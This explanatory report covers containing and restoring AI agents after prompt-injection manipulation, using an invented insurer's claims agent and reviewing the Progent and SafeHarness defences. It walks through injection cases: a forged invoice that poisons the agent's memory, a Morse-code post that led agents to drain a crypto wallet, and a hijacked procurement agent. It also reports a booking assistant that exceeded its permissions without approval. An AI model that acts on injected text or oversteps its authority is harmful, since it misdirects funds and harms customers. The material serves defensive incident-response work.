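# Containing and restoring AI agents after a successful manipulation

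## Manipulated agents and the stages of incident response

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. An agent is manipulated when an outsider gets it to follow instructions or accept claims that its operator did not authorise. A manipulated agent keeps its credentials and continues its ordinary work, but some of its actions serve the outsider. Containing and restoring it is part of incident response, the branch of computer security that deals with attacks after they have succeeded. The field has had written procedures since about 1990, most of them developed for infected machines and stolen user accounts. Much of that experience applies to agents, and where it doesn't, the reason is usually how an agent is built.

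### What an agent consists of

On its own, the language model only takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called scaffolding, turns that text into actions. The operator supplies instructions that describe the job and its limits. Tools connect the agent to services such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service, and the agent holds credentials, such as keys or access tokens, to prove that it may use them. Many agents also keep a memory, a store of notes that the agent writes in one session and reads in the next. Some delegate part of their work to other agents, along with part of the permission to do it. Memory, instructions and configuration make up the agent's persistent state, which carries over between sessions and shapes later decisions.

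Before each step, the scaffolding combines the operator's instructions, the task, some memory entries and the latest tool outputs into a single text. The model reads this text and produces the next action, which the scaffolding executes with the agent's credentials. Nothing reliably separates instructions from the material the agent is working on, so a sentence in an email can take effect as an instruction. Prompt injection is manipulation that exploits this weakness through instructions hidden in content the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output.

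An injected instruction that stays within one session disappears when the session's text is discarded. But if the agent writes the attacker's content into its notes, later sessions start with that content, which now looks like the agent's own record because the original email is no longer visible. Even a wrong account number in the notes can cause harm, and a filter that searches for hidden commands will miss it.

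Security engineers call the underlying fault the confused deputy problem. The name comes from an episode in the 1970s, which *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) calls a "nearly true story". Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) in a protected directory. The compiler had permission to write files there because it recorded usage statistics in that directory. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. The compiler was acting for both Tymshare and the customer, and it had no way to mark whose authority applied to which file.

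Hardy's remedy was the capability, which combines the name of a resource with the right to access it, so that customers can pass on only the rights they have. The security company Semgrep revived the idea for agents in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), which expects agents to greatly increase the number of deputies that can be confused. The comparison is sound as far as it goes, but it understates the agent's exposure. An outsider could mislead Tymshare's compiler only through the file name, whereas an agent takes in free text from many sources, and any of that text may affect how it uses any permission it holds.

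### An insurer's claims agent

In an invented example, an insurer's claims agent pays garages for car repairs. An agent's decision authority is the set of actions it may take without further approval, with their limits on amount, target and time. This agent's authority covers payments of up to 2,000 euros. At 09:00, a forged invoice makes it store a false bank account for one garage. By the time staff notice at 11:30, the agent has made 40 payments of 1,500 euros each, 6 of them to the false account. It has also stored 13 memory entries, and a second agent has copied the one that is false.

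So the agent has sent 9,000 euros to the false account and 51,000 euros to the correct accounts. Every payment was below the limit, and no rule required human involvement. On average the agent made a payment every 3 minutes and 45 seconds and paid the false account every 25 minutes, so about another 1,500 euros will be lost for each 25 minutes that it runs unchanged. Deleting the invoice at 11:30 would not stop the false payments, since the agent no longer needs it.

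### Manipulated agents and agents that err by themselves

Wrong payments can also come from an agent that nobody has manipulated. Models misread documents and invent facts, and some pursue a goal by means their operator never allowed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guides many security teams follow, is building its work on AI incidents around this difference. Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026. In the first, "AI under attack", an adversary compromises the security of an AI system, for instance by prompt injection, by corrupting its data or by stealing the model. The second, "misuse or malfunction", covers harm from the use or failure of a system whose security is intact. It includes criminals' use of models, as well as models that hallucinate or satisfy the letter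 of a goal but miss its purpose.

The claims agent belongs in the first category. It also falls outside *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. Its definition of a control incident covers only "uninstructed" actions, which excludes those caused by prompt injection. A co-founder of the security firm Mitiga calls that exclusion a blind spot in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The exclusion is reasonable as a classification, because an injected agent has been attacked and guidance on cyberattacks should cover it. But NIST has yet to adapt its cyberattack guidance to agents, so the complaint is justified in practice.

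In the first minutes it hardly matters to responders whether the agent was manipulated or went wrong by itself, since stopping the payments is right either way, but it matters a great deal afterwards. If the agent was manipulated, responders need to find what came from outside (a document, a memory entry, the copies made from it), and the adversary may send another invoice tomorrow. If the agent went wrong by itself, the fault lies in the model, the instructions or the way someone set the task, and restoring yesterday's memory may bring the fault back. At 11:30 the insurer's staff see six payments to an account they do not recognise and cannot yet tell which case they have.

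### The stages of response

NIST published its first guide to building an incident response team in 1991. It followed this with Special Publication 800-61 in 2004, a second revision in 2012 and a third in April 2025 (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*). Many practitioners still think of response as the four-phase cycle in the 2012 edition: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity.

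The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaces the circular model with the six Functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. According to the document, the circular model suited a time when incidents were rare, narrow and over within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, in which an organisation sets its policy, learns what its risks are and puts safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover are the incident response itself. Organisations can apply lessons to all six Functions at any time, without waiting for a meeting at the end. They may keep the older model if it suits them better, and the new model still uses its vocabulary.

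The guide takes its definition of an incident from US federal law, which includes anything that actually or imminently jeopardises the integrity of information "without lawful authority". The false bank account qualifies, even though every payment the claims agent made passed the bank's checks. The response to an incident involves containment, eradication and recovery.

Containment means stopping further harm before responders fully understand or remove the cause. Nelson and colleagues describe it as preventing an incident from expanding. Their examples of automatic containment are quarantining malware, moving a compromised computer to an isolated network, and halting an infected container (a packaged program that runs apart from others). They also advise responders to consider how long a measure should last. Responders may have to remove an emergency workaround within hours and a temporary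 one within two weeks, while some measures are permanent.

The guide defines eradication more loosely, as "mitigating an incident's effects", but gives concrete examples such as deleting malware, disabling breached accounts, and dealing with the vulnerabilities the attacker used. For agents, it is more useful to define eradication strictly, as removing the cause of the incident and everything the attacker left behind. At the insurer, that includes removing a line from the memory of a second agent that never read the invoice.

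Recovery means returning the data, agent and service to a verified state and to normal operation. Nelson and colleagues want staff to check backups before restoring from them, and to check the restored systems before putting them online.

The stages overlap, and recovery may begin while the response is still going on. Responders have to balance returning to service quickly against watching the attacker or investigating more thoroughly. An attacker who stays connected while being watched may compromise other systems, and under the guide, the response team must consult the legal department before trying this.

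### Which assumptions fail

A runbook is a written sequence of response steps with triggers, owners, approvals and tests. According to *We're Still Running 1990 Incident Response in a 2026 World* (Trent, 2026), the usual runbooks assume that a person reads an alert, works out how far the damage extends, isolates a machine, deletes the malware, restores from backup and calls a meeting. A manipulated agent may not trigger that alert. Conventional monitoring watches networks, computers and logins, and participants in the NIST workshop warned that it may miss prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The claims agent logged in as itself and used the payment service for its intended purpose, so its six bad payments look like the other 34 in a log of logins and connections.

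Isolating the machine also works less well for agents. An agent acts through services that run elsewhere, and the agent itself may run on a vendor's servers, in which case the insurer has no machine to unplug. Even if the insurer has one, unplugging it leaves access tokens valid, payment orders queued at the bank and the second agent running. The workshop's participants also concluded that isolating a single host may not be enough, and ExecutiveGov lists "authorization-scoped containment" among the matters they thought needed more attention. The term means removing an agent's permissions rather than disconnecting a machine or a network segment. For the insurer, it would mean, for example, that the agent could still read claims but no longer make payments.

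Stopping an agent outright also has drawbacks. Robert Saul, who heads a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, described the choices in an abstract in NIST's workshop speaker list, *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*: killing the agent mid-task, rolling back to an earlier version of the model, or cutting off a knowledge base that other systems depend on. Responders seldom face such choices with an infected laptop, because they can usually replace it.

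The advice to check a backup for indicators of compromise, meaning observable traces of an attack, works well when the trace is a malicious file that a scanner can recognise, but a scanner can't recognise a false account number in the right format. If the insurer restores the agent's memory from the 11:00 backup, the false entry comes back with it. The 08:00 backup doesn't contain the false entry, but it also lacks the 12 true ones the agent has stored since, and the second agent still holds its copy of the false entry and may pass it on again. Choosing an older backup therefore helps less than it does with malware, and someone has to judge whether the entries are true.

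The last assumption is that investigators can repeat what happened. The agent may ignore the same invoice the second time, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, the agent's memory has changed since 09:00, and the vendor may have updated the model. This makes it harder to find the cause, and harder still to test a repair. If the invoice succeeds with probability p on each independent try, an unrepaired agent will pass n tries in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For an invoice that works one time in ten, a single clean replay after a repair is almost no evidence that the repair worked, since an unrepaired agent would pass 90 percent of the time. Ten clean replays would still occur about 35 percent of the time without a repair, and it takes 29 to bring that chance below 5 percent.

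Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, an agent security company, told the workshop's audience to expect weaknesses in every phase of the incident response life cycle. He argued that detection has to examine the model's reasoning, and that containment has to address what the agent is authorised to do. Recovery, in his view, must produce evidence for those who govern the system as well as repaired software, and forensic work fails unless the organisation has captured, before the incident, the records it needs to reproduce the agent's behaviour. Lambros rejected both the view that existing plans already cover AI and the view that responders must start afresh. Saul, in a calmer tone, described the work as the same planning cycle with new assets, new people and new ways to fail, rather than a new discipline. Despite the difference in tone, both speakers keep the existing stages and change what happens within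 them. Both also argue mainly from how agents work and from individual cases. Counts of how often host isolation or restored backups have failed against manipulated agents would be stronger evidence, but there are none in either speaker's abstract.

### What NIST found and what it plans

The workshop took place on 14 May 2026 and drew more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. NIST published the results on 2 November as Internal Report 8621 and announced them in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes its central judgement that life cycles designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when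 responders apply them to AI. This cautious wording fits the evidence from a one-day meeting of practitioners.

Participants asked for contracts that settle notification, audit rights and the handover of evidence in advance, because model providers, cloud companies and resellers may hold the technical records a responder needs or control the means of repair. They wanted organisations to keep a detailed inventory of their models, agents, data sources, identities and outside dependencies, and to govern agents' accounts and permissions more strictly. They also worried that an automated attack or a failing agent might act faster than the people supposed to respond. They did not resolve how to preserve the prompts, outputs and records of tool use that investigators want when these may contain sensitive information the organisation has a duty to protect.

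NIST plans to revise SP 800-61 for AI. It is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, which would cover manipulated agents, and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. It also plans a community of interest to exchange lessons and, within its AI consortium, a task group on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment. Further work would examine guidance on logging and information sharing, and ways to trace what an AI system has done. MeriTalk notes that NIST's road map sets no deadlines. Until the revision appears, an organisation responding to the manipulation of an agent must adapt the 2025 guide itself, with help from industry documents such as CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025).

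## Narrowing what a compromised agent may decide

At 11:30 the insurer's staff do not know what misled the claims agent, but they can find out what the agent is able to do. That is enough to begin authorization-scoped containment by cutting its permissions.

The most detailed official advice on agents' permissions is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), written with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand. It mostly covers building and running agents safely, but much of it also applies during an incident, because responders can only cut permissions that someone defined separately beforehand. The agencies advise organisations to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person approve high-impact actions. An insurer that followed this advice strictly would be unlikely to let an agent pay out 2,000 euros unsupervised.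 Organisations that give agents such authority anyway need a quick way to withdraw it.

### Listing the permissions and ordering the cuts

A usable list breaks each permission into four parts: the action, its target, the limit on it and the approval it needs. The claims agent may pay (action) any account that its memory holds for a garage (target), up to 2,000 euros each time (limit), without asking anyone (approval). This entry shows two weaknesses that "has access to the payment service" would hide. The target comes from the agent's memory, so anyone who alters that memory can change whom the agent may pay. The limit also applies only to each payment, not to the total paid in an hour or a day.

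Suppose the agent may also email garages and customers, update claim records, write to its memory and read claim files. The insurer's list might then look like this:

| Action | Target | Limit | Approval | Harm and reversibility | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Accounts in its memory | 2,000 euros per payment | None | Money leaves; its return depends on others | First |
| Send email | Garages, customers | None | None | Nobody can reliably recall it | First |
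| Update records | Open claims | None | None | The insurer can correct them | Second |
| Write to memory | Its own notes | None | None | Correctable, but a second agent copies them | Second |
| Read | Claim files | None | None | Little harm while nothing can leave | Third |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is much less useful once an outsider influences the agent, because figures from normal operation do not predict what an attacker will choose, so the classification then rests mainly on impact and reversibility. A practical test of reversibility is whether the organisation can undo the action without anyone else's cooperation. The insurer can correct its own claim records, but it needs a bank's cooperation, and perhaps the recipient's, to recover a payment.

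Irreversible actions can look trivial. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes. Although nobody had manipulated it, the assistant changed a booking system, without approval, to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. Someone ranking the assistant's permissions in advance would probably have classed editing the waiting list as minor.

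The ranking determines the order in which the agent loses its permissions. It first loses the ability to message or pay outsiders, since the effects may be permanent. It can then still corrupt the insurer's records and pass false entries to the second agent, so it loses write access next. Read access goes third, because an agent that can only read may still mislead staff who rely on its answers, and it keeps taking in whatever misled it. The last step is to stop the agent completely.

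Some permissions should be removed earlier than their type suggests. A web search sends text to an outside server, so it counts as an outside message. Deleting records that have no backup is as final as a payment. If the agent can change permissions or erase logs, that right should be removed at once. The agencies want organisations to bar agents from modifying their own privileges, and to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

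The order also depends on what kind of incident the responders suspect. For suspected data exposure, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends first disconnecting the affected data source, which limits what the agent can read. If an agent is misusing its tools, the centre recommends disabling them or switching to read-only versions, and requiring approval for high-impact actions. For prompt injection, it recommends blocking the malicious document and adding approval gates, though at the insurer, blocking the invoice would come too late.

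Responders can narrow any of a permission's four parts instead of removing the permission completely. Lowering the insurer's limit to 1,000 euros would have blocked the 34 correct payments as well as the 6 false ones, because each was for 1,500 euros. Requiring approval would have given staff a payment to review every few minutes, and would have helped only if they compared the account with a reliable record. Restricting the target to accounts in a register that the agent could not edit would have stopped only the six false payments. At 11:30, however, staff did not know whether the account number was the only false detail, so it was safer to suspend all payments first and allow payments to registered accounts once someone had checked the register.

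### Where the check belongs

The check that enforces these cuts belongs outside the model, where the scaffolding executes tool calls, because the cuts have to work even if the model doesn't follow them. If the insurer only added "do not make payments" to the agent's instructions, the model would read that sentence together with the memory entries and documents that misled it, and might not follow it.

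A tool call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, for example "pay" with an account number and an amount. A small program between the agent and the payment service checks these against the current rules, then forwards or refuses the call. The program contains no language model and does not read the invoice, so text that persuades the agent has no effect on it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies its rules to tool calls because all of an agent's effects on the outside world pass through them, and because their fixed structure allows rules to describe them precisely.

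The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in a public incident database with a machine-written summary, reports that an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X, and the agents Grok and Bankrbot responded by transferring cryptocurrency worth 150,000 to 200,000 dollars out of a wallet. A cap on transfers would have applied however the instruction was written, even if a filter on incoming text had failed to recognise the code.

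The check also has to run on every call. In an invented scenario from the five-country guidance, a customer-support agent obtains broad access when it starts and keeps relying on the stored decision, which lets an attacker use account functions that should have required a fresh check. The same design would defeat containment, because staff could withdraw the payment permission at 11:31 while the agent went on paying under a decision made that morning. The agencies therefore recommend a central policy decision point that verifies identity and authorisation for each request. How soon a cut takes effect also depends on the credentials already in circulation.

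Even then, a check protects only the routes that pass through it. Shi and colleagues' system can run as a proxy without changes to the agent, but in this form it can't control the agent's built-in tools. A rule also can't detect false information, so the check would have allowed all six bad payments unless it could consult a register of verified accounts.

### Narrowing automatically, widening with approval

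If containment has to wait for a person, the claims agent loses about 60 euros a minute. The agencies recommend "trigger-action protocols" that restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. But software that can change permissions is itself a target, since an attacker would want it to grant more. A one-way rule addresses this by letting software narrow permissions by itself but requiring approval to widen them. Staff can undo a mistaken restriction after some hours of lost service, but money lost through a mistaken grant may be unrecoverable.

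Progent lets a program verify the rule. Its policies are lists of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool depending on the call's arguments. Rules that forbid take precedence, and the system blocks any call that no rule covers. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that it allows nothing the old one did not. Otherwise it is an expansion, even if it is stricter in some respects. Suppose the insurer replaced "up to 2,000 euros to any registered garage" with "up to 500 euros to anyone". The limit is lower, but the agent could now pay 400 euros to a stranger, so the change needs approval.

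An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, compares the two policies by looking for a call that the new one would allow and the old one would not. Progent applies a narrowing immediately and sends an expansion to an approver, which may be a person or a preset rule. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

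In normal operation, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An injected instruction may manipulate this model too. If it then proposes a new permission, the solver still classifies the proposal as an expansion, so the permission does not take effect unnoticed.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks, using GPT-4o both to run the agents and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On ASB, which has ten agent scenarios, it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as before. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. On AgentDojo only 6 percent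 of policy updates were expansions, so a human approver would have had few to review.

These results are weaker evidence for the one-way rule than they first appear. In the main tests the approver accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user. This in effect switched off the one-way rule, so the drop to 1.0 percent came from well-chosen policies. The first policy, without any updates, brought the rate down to 2.5 percent. Automatically refusing all expansions did slightly better than automatically accepting them. Human review brought the rate to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject malicious addresses. The case for the rule rests mainly on the proof, which holds however badly the language model behaves, as long as the approver does not accept every expansion.

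*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises three objections to Progent: it covers only tool calls, its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and malicious tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax its limits. The approval step answers the third objection if someone uses it properly. The other two remain, and Shi and colleagues concede much of this. They exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. The false payments are such an attack, because paying garages is the claims agent's job.

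Progent was designed to prevent attacks, but two of its features would help during containment. It supports fixed policies that take priority over those written for a task, so a call that a fixed policy forbids stays forbidden whatever the task policy allows. Responders could put emergency restrictions in the fixed policies. Each rule also specifies whether a refused call ends the run, asks the user, or returns an error message. By default, the error message encourages the agent to try other tools or arguments. This is helpful in ordinary work, but ending the run or asking the user is better when an agent is under suspicion.

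Automatic narrowing also interrupts service, and an outsider who can trigger it can do so at will. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) therefore recommends automated responses that are "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible". For the insurer, suspending payments to the garage in question and alerting the duty manager would meet that description, but disabling all agents would not.

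### SafeHarness and its levels of degradation

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) goes further by letting software return permissions as well as remove them. Its system, SafeHarness, adds four layers of defence to an agent's scaffolding. The first filters incoming text and labels its source. The second checks each proposed tool call against fixed rules, then has a separate language model examine the riskier calls. If that model is unsure, it also judges whether the user's wishes or an injected instruction caused the call. The third enforces permissions through tokens that expire after 600 seconds or 50 uses of a tool, an idea close to the capabilities that Hardy recommended. The fourth handles recovery.

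Every three steps, the fourth layer saves a checkpoint of the file system, the length of the execution history and the agent's protected memory. If the second layer diagnoses an injection, SafeHarness restores the latest checkpoint and raises the degradation level by one. If the language model merely finds a call unsafe, it raises the level without restoring a checkpoint. The agent may use all its tools at level 0. Level 1 removes destructive tools, level 2 also removes network tools, level 3 also removes tools that execute programs, and level 4 allows only reading. After five consecutive safe actions, the level drops by one. A separate monitor tracks the last 20 actions, and if more than 30 percent of them broke a rule, the language model checks every later call.

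The experiment used the first 200 of the 2,000 safety-critical tasks in Agent-SafetyBench. In 63 percent of the full set, the correct response is to refuse. Lin and colleagues ran the tasks without an attack and under five kinds of attack, including poisoned tool outputs and invented conversation history. They used three agent designs: a simple loop of reasoning and tool use, a pair in which one agent criticises the other, and an agent that stores skills in memory as it works. Each ran on DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without extended reasoning. They compared SafeHarness with four alternatives: no protection, a safety policy in the prompt, an external filter, and a filter combined with a language model that audits the agent's reasoning. GPT-4o-mini graded all 36,000 runs.

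The table gives the percentage of runs with unsafe behaviour, excluding runs where the agent never reached a safety-relevant decision, and the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Agent design and mode | Unsafe, no protection | Unsafe, policy in prompt | Unsafe, SafeHarness | Attacks succeeding, no protection | Attacks succeeding, SafeHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | 51.2 | 40.7 | 28.7 | 49.2 | 26.4 |
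| Simple loop, reasoning | 57.3 | 43.1 | 34.6 | 56.2 | 32.3 |
| Agent and critic | 45.0 | 31.9 | 26.3 | 39.4 | 20.2 |
| Agent and critic, reasoning | 48.2 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 45.2 | 28.7 |
| Skill memory | 62.0 | 54.2 | 39.2 | 60.9 | 38.0 |
| Skill memory, reasoning | 61.8 | 49.5 | 38.1 | 61.6 | 36.9 |

On average, SafeHarness cut unsafe behaviour by about 38 percent and successful attacks by about 42 percent compared with no protection. Completion rates hardly changed for two of the three designs, but for the design with the critic they fell from 86.5 to 77.9 percent without extended reasoning and from 91.3 to 83.7 percent with it. The paper's text gives the fall in unsafe behaviour with extended reasoning as 22.7 to 23.7 points for all three designs, but its table shows only 14.5 points for the design with the critic.

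SafeHarness did better overall than every alternative, yet more than a quarter of the runs stayed unsafe in each row. The results were worst in the situation most like the insurer's, where the attack consisted of invented conversation history and the agent had a skill memory. Without extended reasoning, 71.8 percent of those runs were unsafe with no protection, 77.3 percent with a safety policy in the prompt and 56.0 percent with SafeHarness. The written policy did not help there, which supports placing the check outside the model, but more than half of the runs were still unsafe with the outside checks.

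The experiment has other weaknesses. All four layers were active together, so the results can't be used to work out how much the degradation levels contributed. The tools were simulated. GPT-4o-mini both graded the runs and judged tool calls inside SafeHarness, so an error it made while protecting the agent could recur in the grading. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the tools were simulated and that model judges in general can be biased, and they leave open how SafeHarness would fare against attackers who adapt to it.

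An organisation should not use SafeHarness's rule for regaining permissions on a manipulated agent, because twenty harmless actions are enough to climb from level 4 back to full authority. An agent without access to payments can easily read twenty claim files correctly, but that is no evidence of whom it will pay once access returns. Even if payments had been allowed, runs of five correct ones would have been common, because the claims agent made on average between five and six correct payments for each false one. Restoring the latest checkpoint at 11:30 would not have helped either, since the checkpoint would have contained the false entry. It makes sense to let software lower an agent's authority in steps, as SafeHarness does, but to require approval for each step back up, after tests aimed at the fault.

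### When a cut is worth its cost

Removing any of an agent's permissions interrupts useful work, and responders usually have to decide before they know whether the agent is compromised. Let p be the probability that the agent is compromised, L the hourly loss if a compromised agent keeps the permission, and C the hourly loss from removing it. The expected hourly loss is p × L if the agent keeps the permission and C if responders remove it, whether or not the agent is compromised. Removing the permission therefore has the lower expected loss when p × L > C, or p > C/L.

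The insurer's agent made six false payments in two and a half hours, or 2.4 an hour. At 1,500 euros each, L is 3,600 euros an hour. If suspending payments costs 500 euros an hour in staff time and delayed repairs, the threshold is 500/3,600, or about 0.14. The insurer should therefore suspend payments when p is above 0.14, even if it thinks the agent is probably sound. Since a suspension stops wrong payments whatever their cause, p can include the chance that the agent is making errors without having been manipulated.

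Estimating p is harder. Suppose an agent is compromised in 1 percent of the hours it works, and an alarm goes off in 90 percent of those hours and 5 percent of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability of compromise after an alarm is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495), or about 0.15, just enough to justify the cut. If the alarm went off in 10 percent of the uncompromised hours, the probability would be 0.08 and the cut would no longer be justified. So even an alarm that detects 90 percent of compromised hours may be too weak to trigger a suspension by itself. Six payments to an account that nobody recognises are much stronger evidence, unless garages often change banks.

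The figure for L is also doubtful, because it assumes that the attacker will continue at the same pace. The claims agent makes 16 payments an hour and may pay up to 2,000 euros each time. If every payment went to the false account at the maximum amount, the loss would be 32,000 euros an hour, and the threshold would fall to 1.6 percent. The loss could be higher still, since nothing limits the number of payments. If the agent's permissions included an hourly cap on the total, the insurer could read the maximum hourly loss directly from them.

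The rule also treats all losses as sums of money that can be weighed against each other. It doesn't account for harm that money can't repair, such as the publication of a customer's medical report, or for a loss large enough to threaten the company. For permissions that could lead to such harm or loss, an organisation should set a fixed trigger in advance and cut them on reasonable suspicion, without a calculation.

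The calculation also omits attackers who provoke false alarms. If a strange invoice is enough to suspend payments, anyone who can send one can cost the insurer 500 euros an hour. After a few false alarms, staff may raise the threshold or ignore the alarm, which makes a real attack easier. Limiting the automatic cut to the garage concerned and having a person review each cut within a set time both make false alarms less rewarding for attackers. Making and reversing a cut may also have a fixed cost. At 300 euros, it would raise the insurer's threshold for a one-hour suspension from 0.14 to 0.22.

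### Partial narrowing or immediate shutdown

The same calculation applies to stopping the agent completely, but only the additional benefit counts. Suppose a full stop costs 2,000 euros an hour, 1,500 more than suspending payments. The suspension already prevents the false payments, so the extra cost has to be justified by the harm the agent could do with its remaining permissions. If that harm is below 1,500 euros an hour, a full stop is not worth the extra cost even when the compromise is certain. If the agent could leak customer data at a cost of 5,000 euros an hour, a full stop is worth it once the probability of compromise, p, reaches 0.3.

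Partial narrowing has practical advantages as well. Staff will act sooner if a measure costs 500 euros an hour instead of 2,000, and a false alarm does less damage. The agent can go on sorting claims and preparing payments for people to check. A sudden stop may also leave work half done, for instance a claim that the agent has marked as paid but not yet paid.

The argument for shutdown is that responders may know too little to narrow the agent's permissions safely. Narrowing works only if they know all of the agent's permissions, can enforce the cuts outside the model, and have guessed correctly which permissions the attacker can use. The five-country guidance gives the invented example of a procurement agent whose broad access nobody reviewed after deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments.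 The logs look legitimate, and other agents trust the results. If responders removed only the permission to approve payments, the attacker could still change contracts.

The guidance recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, but also that they keep some functions running when others fail. The agencies do not explain how to choose between the two during an attack. In separate advice from July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent among possible oversight measures, so an organisation that prefers to disable only some functions still needs a working way to stop the agent.

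The choice between narrowing and a full stop often depends on how long narrowing would take. If the insurer already has a list of the agent's permissions and a tested switch for payments, narrowing is as quick as stopping, and it should suspend payments and outside email together. If it first has to find out which permissions the agent has, it must either stop the agent completely or let it keep running in the meantime. Stopping is then the better choice once p exceeds 2,000/3,600, or about 0.56, and the six payments to an unknown account probably justify that much suspicion. Staff can restore reading and other low-risk functions as soon as they have the list. A full stop is also the right choice when the agent can change its own permissions or logs, or when suspicious actions continue after a restriction that should have prevented them, because responders can then no longer rely on the checks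 that make partial narrowing safe.

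## Revoking credentials and stopping delegated work

Suppose the insurer's staff notice the false payments at 11:30 and withdraw the claims agent's permission to pay at 11:40. The check outside the model then refuses the agent's payment calls, but its credentials still work on any route that bypasses the check, and other systems may already hold work that the agent gave them. Staff therefore have to revoke the credentials, making them invalid before they expire, and deal with the waiting work separately.

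### What outlives the agent

Many agents obtain credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets software act on someone's behalf without that person's password. An authorization server issues the agent an access token to attach to each request. This token usually lasts minutes or hours. The server often also issues a refresh token, which lasts much longer and lets the agent get new access tokens without anyone approving them. An API key is a fixed secret that typically works until someone deletes it. A session is a login that a service has already accepted, and many services do not check the credential again while the session is open.

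Work can continue after the agent is stopped. A queued job may run under the queue's own credentials, a schedule may restart the agent, and another agent may hold permissions that the claims agent passed on. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists the usual signs that an agent has stopped and what each leaves unresolved. A confirmed cancellation means only that some system accepted the request to cancel. After a process exits, its authority may survive in queues, timers or remote tasks. Revoking a token may not disable cached permissions or credentials derived from the token, or stop jobs that a service has already accepted. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six agent frameworks and found that in all of them work could still take effect after the framework had reported a cancellation.

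### The order of revocation

Staff should shut off the source of new credentials before they revoke the existing ones. If they revoke only the access token, the agent can use its refresh token to get another one seconds later. For the claims agent, a workable order would be:

| Step | What it stops | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse payments at the check | New payment calls through the check | Calls by other routes |
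| Disable the agent's account and revoke its refresh tokens | The issue of new access tokens | Access tokens already issued, API keys |
| Revoke access tokens and delete API keys | New requests to services that apply the revocation | Open sessions, cached permissions |
| Close sessions | Requests over existing logins | Jobs that services have accepted |
| Cancel queued jobs and schedules | Work that has not started | Work in progress, orders already at the bank |
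| Withdraw permissions passed to other agents | Use of the claims agent's authority by others | Those agents' own permissions, and false facts in their memory |

If enough people are available, they can carry out the steps in parallel. Someone working alone should follow the order, but do a step earlier if it would stop a harmful job that is about to run.

Zhu and Wang tested whether the later steps are necessary. They distinguish a cut, where the issuer stops giving out new authority under the old grant, from a fence, where the service that performs the action refuses anything still relying on that grant. In their simulation, a worker program had already scheduled an action when the stop order came. The action went through in both runs that used only cancellation and in the one run that used only a cut. The service refused it in both runs that used a cut and a fence. The simulation ran on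 one machine with no outside services, so it supports the logic but does not show how a real payment service would behave. At the insurer, the fence would be a rule in the payment service that rejects any order from the claims agent's account, including orders already in the queue.

The protocol gives one of three verdicts: stopped, not stopped or indeterminate. If a service supplies no evidence, the verdict stays indeterminate however long the team waits. A response team can adopt this convention without new software, and doing so prevents a colleague from taking "we sent the request" to mean "it has stopped".

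### Permissions passed to other agents

An agent can receive the same permission from several others, so it is hard to decide which agents should lose access. Suppose the insurer's second agent may read claim files because both the claims agent and a complaints agent gave it permission. If staff withdraw the claims agent's delegation and cut off every agent below it, they also interrupt work for the complaints agent. If the second agent had passed its permission to an agent at another company, a search of the insurer's own systems would not find that agent.

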